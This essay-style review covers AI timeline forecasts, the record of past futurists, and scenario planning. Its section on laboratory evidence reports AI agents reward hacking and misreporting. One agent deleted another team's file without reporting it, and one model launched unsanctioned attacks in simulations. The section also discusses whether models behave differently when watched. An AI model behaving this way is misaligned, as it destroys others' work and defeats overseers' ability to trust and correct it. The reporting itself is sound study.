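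All the forecasters in the group now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. By this they meant an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also saw a 35–65% chance that an AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

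This miss is awkward for critics who think *AI 2027* is exaggerated, because progress on the step that drives its plot was faster than the authors expected. But it is also a reason to trust their model less. If the model was sound, an acceleration this large had only a 4% chance. To use invented figures, a reader might have been 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought that such an acceleration had a 30% chance if it wasn't. After the METR report, that reader should be only about 35% sure that the model is sound.

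Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the median remaining simulation, a superhuman researcher arrived in February 2027. This procedure shows what would happen if the model were right and the world had turned out to be one of its least likely cases. If the model is wrong in some other way, the remaining simulations will be wrong too. The group also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and called its analysis of why the model had failed highly preliminary.

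The measurement may be wrong, not the model. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considered plausible, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times. That would have been unremarkable, because it falls within the 1.15 to 1.3 times that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected from AI this year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

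Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed-up all along. On that view, forecasters made large revisions in November because they had discounted what the companies were saying. Mowshowitz still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

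In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that the forecasts rest on tidy tests. Data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI show that it completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the time horizon in *AI 2027*, so the gap between the scenario and real use was widening. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the only company that METR studied.

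The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster compared METR's tests with large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. The forecaster had expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times as long on these tasks as on METR's tests, but found it to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it was a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. A single time horizon for AI therefore does not show the large difference between work that a computer can check and work that a person has to judge, and an intelligence explosion needs both kinds of work.

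### How other forecasters did

Comparing the authors' record with other people's helps show whether they have special insight. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most participants had found the survey through social media and a newsletter on AI. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

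| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

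The forecasters predicted test scores fairly well but did poorly on effects in the wider world. They underestimated revenue by about half and overestimated public concern threefold. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention, so this may be a common mistake among people who work on AI. It also predicted that AI would reach 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. AI had passed that mark by the end of the year, at most six months later than predicted.

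The participants also underestimated one kind of danger. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI compares this with a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, drastically underestimated how much AI could help. The participants probably expected faster near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, but still greatly underestimated revenue.

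This record counts against a simple version of the projection claim. If fear or excitement had inflated the forecasts of people who worry about AI, those forecasts should mostly have been too high, but the participants overestimated only the SWE-bench score and public concern. The record covers only one year, though, and mainly concerns what AI can do and earn. It does not include forecasts of whether AI systems will turn on people, so it cannot show whether fear has distorted them.

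### Laboratory evidence about behaviour

Experiments support several of the behavioural claims in *AI 2027*. Its fictional AI flatters researchers, and in rigged demonstrations it hides evidence of failure to get better ratings. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. The table combines Gray Swan's rates with those in Fakti's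 *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates confirm that AI agents cheat, but the large differences between models are evidence against the idea that cheating comes with ability. OpenAI's model is among the most capable in the world and cheated least. Developers can evidently train models to cheat less, at least in situations like those that Gray Swan tests.

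Whether an agent cheats may also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

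Vaid then gave agents a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing one agent at a time, as Gray Swan did, could therefore miss much of the problem in companies that run thousands of agents together.

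The next step in *AI 2027* is from cheating to an AI with long-term aims of its own, and the evidence for this step is much thinner. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports Gray Swan's view that a model's conduct on small tasks is a warning about larger ones. The worry is reasonable, but an agent that deletes a file to finish a job may have no aim beyond finishing the job. The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to observing the feared behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) found that the model tried to attack systems outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models did. However, the assignment was a hacking test, and the model may have been pursuing it too far.

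### How far early success supports the ending

When an early prediction in a scenario comes true, the scenario's ending becomes more likely only if people who doubt the ending expected that prediction to fail. Rapid growth in AI company revenue fits *AI 2027* and the optimistic scenario of an investor such as Marc Andreessen equally well, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

Epoch AI's survey also found that participants who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take decades longer, disagree less about how quickly test scores will rise than about what the scores mean, so a year of correct test-score predictions cannot settle their disagreement.

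Some sceptics had doubted that AI would speed up AI research this much, this soon. METR's estimate, if it holds, removes one of their reasons for rejecting the intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of this but denies that it brings superintelligence close. An AI that can run a laboratory's research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that it can collect only slowly. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings are not evidence for or against this obstacle. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments, rather than AI's own work, explains part of the acceleration.

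Support therefore gets weaker at each later stage of the story. AI has become a strong programmer and hacker, as predicted. One good but heavily censored study supports the claim that AI now speeds up its own development. The claim that a superhuman researcher would soon surpass experts in every field rests mainly on extrapolation. Even the authors gave the AI's particular goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. No experiment has shown that such an AI could overpower everyone who tried to stop it.

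Better tests of behaviour might strengthen the evidence for the later stages, but the scenario itself makes the results hard to interpret. If an AI could make Bostrom's treacherous turn, a cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that training has worked or that the model has learned when people are watching. *AI 2027* raises this doubt about its own fictional AI. It says that a conclusive answer would require examining an AI's internal workings, and that the techniques for this were not yet good enough.

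## How earlier visions of the future turned out

Most AI scenarios are too recent to check against events, but many older visions of the future described dates that have now passed. If present fears distort people's view of the future, the most frightened authors' visions should have been the least accurate. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from a few famous cases and from reviews of the accuracy of hundreds of old predictions, most of them about technology rather than disaster.

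### Four frightening futures

In May 1871 *Blackwood's Magazine* published "The Battle of Dorking", an anonymous story by George Chesney, an officer in the Royal Engineers. Prussia and its German allies had just defeated France, and British officers worried that their own army was as unprepared as the French army had been. In Chesney's story, a veteran tells his grandchildren how a German-speaking enemy conquered Britain. New weapons destroy the Royal Navy, much of the army is overseas, and half-trained volunteers lose a battle in the Surrey hills. Britain then loses its empire.

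George Chesney's story "The Battle of Dorking" (1871) described a German invasion of Britain. Britain did go to war with Germany in 1914, but no German army landed. Chesney's many imitators also wrote about invasions of Britain, choosing the invader to suit the diplomacy of the day. In William Le Queux's novel of 1894, France and Russia invade and Germany comes to Britain's aid. In his novel of 1906, the Germans invade.

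Arthur Conan Doyle's "Danger!", a late story of this kind from July 1914, was much more accurate. In it, a tiny country defeats Britain by sinking its food ships with submarines. The magazine that published it asked naval experts for their opinions, and one admiral doubted that any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships. German submarines were doing so within a year, and in the spring of 1917 they came close to cutting off Britain's supplies.

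H. G. Wells also feared a war between the great powers when he wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913. He was a novelist with no institution behind him, and he took his physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that Wells dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, then described atomic energy for industry and a world war in 1956 in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. The survivors set up a world government.

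French scientists announced artificial radioactivity in early 1934, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, eleven years before Wells's date. The novel anticipated the introduction and use of nuclear weapons, as PIR Center's *«The World Set Free» Review* (2023) notes. Unlike the real bombs, Wells's go on exploding for weeks, and airmen drop them by hand. No atomic war has destroyed the world's great cities, and there is no world government. Szilard found the novel "exceedingly vivid and realistic" up to the destruction of the cities and a little utopian after that.

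Szilard famously read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. By his own account, the novel did not give him the idea. It made a great impression on him, but he took it for fiction and didn't wonder whether such things could happen. In September 1933 he read in a London newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as "moonshine". Szilard was still thinking about this when he crossed a street and realised how a chain reaction might work.

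Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and, because he had read Wells's novel, wanted to keep it from becoming public. The only way to do that was to give it to the government, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty, and it stayed secret until 1949. In this case Wells's fears were a better guide than the calm of the expert, who had also said that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use.

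Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) at the urging of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group. He feared that the world's population was outgrowing its food supply. The book opens with the prediction that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

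Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that the world death rate would rise. The death rate fell instead. Famines did kill people in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but the deaths numbered in the millions at most. Ehrlich was right that the population would grow greatly, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion now. He did not foresee how quickly farmers in Asia would adopt high-yield wheat and rice, or how far birth rates would fall. A later edition changed "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s". Ehrlich has since denied that he ever made predictions. He did offer the book's three short stories about the future only as possibilities, but its opening is a forecast.

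A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) at the request of the Club of Rome, an association of business people, scientists and officials. The team feared that a growing economy would run out of resources or poison its surroundings. They built a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and resources, and ran it with different assumptions. In the "standard run", which continued existing trends, industry and food production peak and then collapse in the first half of the twenty-first century, and population falls later.

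*The Limits to Growth* mainly forecast a collapse that would only be starting about now, but many people remember it as wrongly predicting that the world would run out of oil and metals by 2000. In 2008 Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, compared 30 years of data with three runs of the book's model and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, who then worked at the accounting firm KPMG, found that newer data fitted two other runs best. One assumes twice the resources of the standard run and still ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline.

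These comparisons show that the model described growth fairly well. But people who rejected the book also expected growth, so this match is weak evidence of a coming collapse. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, Mullins (2018) could check only three from the book, and two of them came true.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

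To compare fearful visions with others, this table sorts them by how strongly they reflect a fear of their time and by whether they came true. All four cases above reflect a strong fear, so the bottom row uses two predictions that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made in 1964 about 2014.

| | Borne out | Not borne out |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong fear of the period** | Wells on atomic bombs | Chesney on invasion, Ehrlich on famine |
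| **Little or no fear** | Asimov on telephone screens that show documents and books | Asimov on ground vehicles that hover a foot or two up |

*The Limits to Growth* is a fearful vision whose main forecast does not fit either column yet. Wells would move to the other column if one counted the part of his novel about world government. Adding Conan Doyle's submarines would make the top row look better, and adding Le Queux's two invasions would make it look worse.

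The table shows that predictions shaped by strong fear can succeed or fail, but it can't show which is more common. People remember old predictions because they came strikingly true or failed embarrassingly, and a failed prediction of disaster makes a better story than a failed prediction about household technology.

Suppose that fearful and calm authors each made 200 predictions, and that 20 in each group came true, so the two groups were equally accurate. Suppose also that later writers remember 10 of the successful predictions from each group, but 60 of the fearful authors' failed predictions and only 10 of the calm authors'. Then 10 of the 70 remembered fearful predictions came true (14%), compared with 10 of the 20 remembered calm ones (50%). Anyone who judged from the remembered predictions would wrongly conclude that fear makes predictions less accurate.

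To measure how often predictions that reflected the fears of their time proved accurate, researchers would have to collect predictions before knowing how they turned out. Some readers could then judge how strongly each prediction reflected a fear of its time, while others, who had not seen those judgements, graded its accuracy. Existing reviews have collected predictions and graded their accuracy, but they did not record how strongly each one reflected such a fear.

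### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known review covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenario writing, and Anthony Wiener. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts from industry and universities graded the list.

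Each expert independently scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 one that had not happened yet, and a 4 one that was wrong. A 5 ("What?") meant that the expert could not see what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower. This rule is demanding, since a forecast that got a 2 from seven experts and a 5 from one would average 2.4 and fail.

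About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rate was about 80% in computers and communication, and 50% or lower in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace. The highest-scoring forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and various uses of lasers. The lowest-scoring were human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

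Some of these failed predictions came from the hopes of the period. When Kahn and Wiener were writing, the US government had a programme to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, and engineers had proposed using them to dig canals and harbours.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which could mean several things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out what they probably meant from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They rated those as even bets, give or take a factor of five, or between 17% and 83% likely. If they thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, they must have given each a probability above 83%, but only 45% came true.

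Muehlhauser also points out that there is nothing to compare the 45% with. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were, so it is hard to tell whether Kahn and Wiener were better forecasters than their contemporaries.

### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Coefficient Giving at the time. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose these three, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

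Arb collected 475 essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and left out their stories. It graded each prediction as right or wrong, with a third grade for ambiguous predictions and near misses, and rated its difficulty from 1 for something already widely known to 5 for something that no existing trend suggested. It also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reported the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving out the ambiguous ones and near misses.

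| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Economic and cultural effects | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) |

The column on economic and cultural effects comes from subtracting the technology predictions from the totals.

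Karnofsky concluded that the record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein was "fine". He thought Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein poor, since many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that nobody would travel through time. Leech (2022) similarly concluded in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that their record was neither great nor terrible.

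Karnofsky then argued that if novelists guessing casually were right almost half the time, people should take careful forecasts about AI seriously. These forecasters survey hundreds of experts, weigh objections and practise estimating probabilities. He added that even if the AI forecasts were only as good as the novelists', they would justify far more attention.

That last step is the weakest. The 44% is an average over many kinds of prediction, most of them about ordinary products or space travel, so it doesn't give the probability that any particular bold claim is true. A forecaster who is right about telephones half the time may be right about the end of the world far less often. The choice of writers may also have raised the figure, as a reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested, because authors whose ideas about the future soon looked ridiculous were less likely to become classics.

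### Why the reviews disagree

A much harsher review appeared on a programmer's blog in 2022. The reviewer started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the predictions that were old and definite enough to check. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, did best, with 10% right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The reviewer found the predictions of several others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, too vague to score.

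Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions vary widely. A business associate of his rated 115 of 147 correct and another 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. A harsher reviewer checked the Wikipedia list the associate had cited and found 4 of 59 correct. Karnofsky describes a third assessment, in which volunteers graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019. They gave about three times as many "false" or "weakly false" grades as "true" or "weakly true" ones. The harsher reviewer objected that this count pooled votes from people who had graded different predictions. When the reviewer averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of 105 came closest to a plain "true".

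Much of the gap between this review and the others comes from whose forecasts were graded. The reviewer accepted that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the futurists under stricter rules. When different people graded the same list, the results were close. Andy Hines, who directs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, judged that 49% of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts had clearly happened, while Albright's panel put the figure at 45%. Hines had expected a higher figure, since he and his colleagues had rated about 67% of their own forecasts as accurate.

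How near misses are counted can change a score more than who does the grading. Hines thought that another 25% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had come close, and counting them would raise the score from 49% to 74%. If every ambiguous prediction and near miss in Arb's data counted as wrong, Asimov's score would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%.

When a prediction is worded vaguely, its grade depends heavily on the grader's judgment. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb at first marked this as right. A reader pointed out that planes have autopilots but no central computer flies them all. Arb, which paid people for finding mistakes, changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss. A harsh reviewer would have thrown out some of the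 Asimov predictions that Arb counted as successes, because Asimov had written only that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove wrong.

Language models might make such grading less laborious, but it still requires judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave a model one of Asimov's newspaper articles and had it find and grade the predictions. Ten of its predictions were also in Arb's set, and seven of those received the same grade from both. Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks.

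A forecast's difficulty matters most when comparing fearful forecasters with calm ones, because predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually safe. A forecaster who predicted every New Year's Day from 1900 to 1999 that no world war would begin that year would have been right 98 times out of 100, and wrong in 1914 and 1939. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who made extreme claims. Betting this way usually wins, but it gives little warning of the rare cases when an extreme claim is true. A fair comparison would have to measure each forecast against what well-informed people expected at the time, information that Muehlhauser could not find for 1967.

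Coefficient Giving commissioned or published the work by Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Mullins. It also has an interest in the answer, because its case for funding research on AI risk depends partly on long-range forecasts. But it has published results that weaken that case, including Muehlhauser's finding that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

### Right about machines, wrong about people

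The reviews agree more that predictions about the effects of technology are less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Together, the three science-fiction writers were right in 110 of 216 predictions (51%) about what technology could do, and in 61 of 173 (35%) about its economic and cultural effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same pattern in predictions Americans made in that half-century. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and those about effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology.

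Forecasters often wrongly assume that people will want whatever engineers can build. In *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay reviewed the forecasts of the Hudson Institute, the think tank where Kahn and Wiener worked, and noted that automated department stores had become feasible but people did not want them. A Scientific American article on Asimov's predictions for 2014 attributed several of his misses to a lack of will. For example, Asimov expected a worldwide campaign for birth control and underestimated the opposition to contraception.

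Electronics was the main exception to the disappointments. Kay thought it was the one large field in which projecting the trends of the 1960s would have led someone to expect too little. In *Technological predictions*, the writer Dan Wang found that most of the forecasts he read from before 1950 had come true, but most of the later ones had not, except in communications. This could count in favour of AI scenarios, since AI is a computing technology. But the successful forecasts in Albright's review were about things like computers becoming common in business, and few required forecasters to predict who would hold power as a result.

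Some predicted dates were too early and others too late. The article on Asimov concluded that almost every technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. However, Wells predicted the atomic bomb eleven years later than it arrived, and Mullins found no general tendency for forecasts to be early or late.

Mullins examined 435 forecasts from 16 reports by governments, think tanks and other organisations. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. For instance, an event that Kahn and Wiener had expected in 2000 could happen at any time from about 1990 to 2010. Even with this allowance, only 35% succeeded, including 12 of the 32 that Mullins checked from Kahn and Wiener's book. Ten-year forecasts succeeded about as often as those of more than twenty years. The success rate was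 41% for population, 37% for technology and only 18% for the economy.

It is less clear whether expertise helps. The harsh reviewer thought that good predictors knew their subjects deeply and studied their own mistakes, and cited a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, and the heads of Microsoft in the 1990s, whose internal memos predicted the future of the internet very accurately. But the reviewer had picked these people from memory because they had been right. Wise, who did not select for success, found that specialists were no better than anyone else at predicting the future of their field.

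The AI Futures Project said the worst misses in *AI 2027* were on Chinese policy and public attention. Past forecasters also predicted badly how governments, companies and the public would react. The later stages of most AI scenarios depend on such reactions, which is a reason to doubt their endings but not to assume they are too gloomy. Ehrlich was too pessimistic because he underestimated farmers and parents, while the admiral who dismissed Conan Doyle's submarines was too optimistic about how governments would behave in war.

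## The case for writing scenarios and the objections to it

Fewer than half of Herman Kahn's forecasts for the year 2000 came true, but he also wrote about the future to help people plan. In the 1950s he worked at RAND, where analysts had to plan for a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Nobody had ever fought one, so Kahn invented wars and worked through them step by step. Writers on advanced AI also lack past cases to learn from, and they have borrowed a good deal from Kahn and from later planners at the oil company Shell.

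### Invented wars and an oil shock

Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on "causal processes and decision-points". They wanted a scenario to show how a situation could come about and what each side could do at each step to prevent it. An unlikely scenario can still be useful. A general who reads about a war started by a false alarm may add a second check, even if he thinks that war improbable.

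Scenario writers, however, have to make up whatever the evidence can't supply. In *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005), the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi describes how heavily Kahn's work relied on intuition and simulation. Peter Galison, a historian of science, uses the phrase "state science fiction" for invented futures that governments commission and use for planning. In one of his cases, experts had to imagine who might dig into a nuclear waste store in New Mexico during the next 10,000 years.

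Planners can also fixate on one scenario. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who points out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was highly unlikely. She argues that planning for it encouraged the military to keep its weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

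Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at Shell in the early 1970s, found his first scenarios of little use because they only combined obvious uncertainties, such as a high or low oil price, and gave managers no reason to act differently. He then began to separate what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. He gave the example that once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anybody can predict floods downstream a few days later. In the oil market, demand was rising fast, while several exporting countries already earned more than they could spend and would soon have reason to hold back production. Wack concluded that a steep price rise was coming, though he could not say exactly when.

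Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the months after October 1973. By Wack's account, Shell adapted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought about such a shock. This is modest evidence for his method, since it is one company's success, reported by the man who ran its planning.

Wack did not try to identify the most likely future, and planning only for that future can be a mistake. Suppose a farmer gives a dry summer a 40% chance, an ordinary one 35% and a wet one 25%. A crop that earns $100,000 in a dry summer and nothing otherwise earns $40,000 on average, while a hardier crop earns $60,000 in any weather. A farmer who planned only for the most likely summer would plant the first crop and earn $20,000 less on average. Kokotajlo and colleagues called *AI 2027* their "best guess", so a government that prepared only for that scenario would make the same mistake.

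### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Supporters of a policy write a concrete story in which a government tries it, and they keep asking what happens next. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group argues that many proposals for governing advanced AI fail this test.

Writing a scenario can show that a proposal has little content or relies on a bad analogy. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI may try to describe it and find that they have no idea who would vote on what. Retraining has helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI does all office work, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers would take and how soon AI could do those too. The group also quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the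 United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. For example, it might hack China's AI projects, sell China the technology, or just enjoy the growth until China caught up.

The writer also has to check that each actor in the story is serving its own interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty that works only because neither country looks for a way around it fails this test. One reader objected that leaders often act from ego, not national interest, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The group allows such behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it.

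The group's best evidence for writing scenarios comes from its own work. It wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. While writing it, the group realised that a robust agreement would require technology for each side to check what the other was doing, and that much of this technology did not exist. It added a crash programme called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story and changed its policy priorities.

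Scenario scrutiny exposed a serious gap here, though an arms-control expert might have found it by asking how each side would check on the other. To test whether the story itself helps, researchers could give teams a policy with known flaws, have half of them write stories and the other half memos, and count the flaws each half found. The AI Futures Project offers examples but no comparison of this kind.

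The result of the test also depends on which story people write. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the damage they cause. In *AI 2027*, such a law would hardly affect the leading company's choice between trusting an AI that may be plotting against it and losing its lead to China. But the group concedes that people who worry mainly about criminals using AI would write a different story, in which the courts survive and liability matters. Someone who writes both the policy and the story can easily, without meaning to, write a story in which the policy works. The group therefore suggests that outsiders ask awkward questions, such as what would happen if the head of the company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

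The group itself acknowledges that a plausible story in which a policy works is only a minimum requirement. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should ask for but which isn't enough to win the contract. It also lists several drawbacks. A story doesn't show which of its details are guesses or which ones matter, because nobody wants to read that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AI. Busy officials take longer to read a story than a list of principles. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, and may become too attached to one future.

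### Why a detailed story seems likely

In a footnote, the group mentions the simulation heuristic as a psychological reason for this false confidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in 1982 for people's habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it.

In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues tested whether imagining a disease changes how likely people think they are to catch it. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it had familiar symptoms, such as tiredness, muscle aches and headaches, while others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the obscure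 ones thought they were less likely to.

If the same effect holds for AI, detailed stories could lead readers to overrate the risk of a sudden takeover, because robots and bioweapons are easy to picture. Readers who try and fail to imagine the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe may underrate that risk.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that extra detail can mislead professionals. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of experts to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the average estimate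 for it was about three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Each added step makes a story less probable, but it can make the story seem more probable by explaining the next step.

Montgomery and Nelson warn that frightening stories add to the problem, because fearful people tend to treat possible events as probable. Writing several scenarios is of limited help, because officials often fix on one of them.

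### AI 2040

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy recommendation in the form of a story. The project called Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but a deal between the United States and China delays it by ten years.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) recounts the plot in detail. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown, which China accepts. Companies declare their chips, each government inspects the other's data centres, and both countries stop training new models until they have better ways to check on each other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

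Research resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all of it public, so that outsiders can check it and dozens of companies can catch up. China builds new data centres in Canada and America builds them in Mongolia, so each country would expect to lose the machines within its rival's reach if the deal collapsed. In 2035 the two countries halt AI progress at the level of the best human experts, and AI systems at that level help researchers work out how to make stronger ones trustworthy. In 2040 people hand over control of important institutions to AI, and the careful development of superintelligence begins.

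Hamamoto also reports the estimates that the group published alongside the story. Eli Lifland estimated how well each plan would work if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Lifland and four of his co-authors each estimated how likely each plan was to happen.

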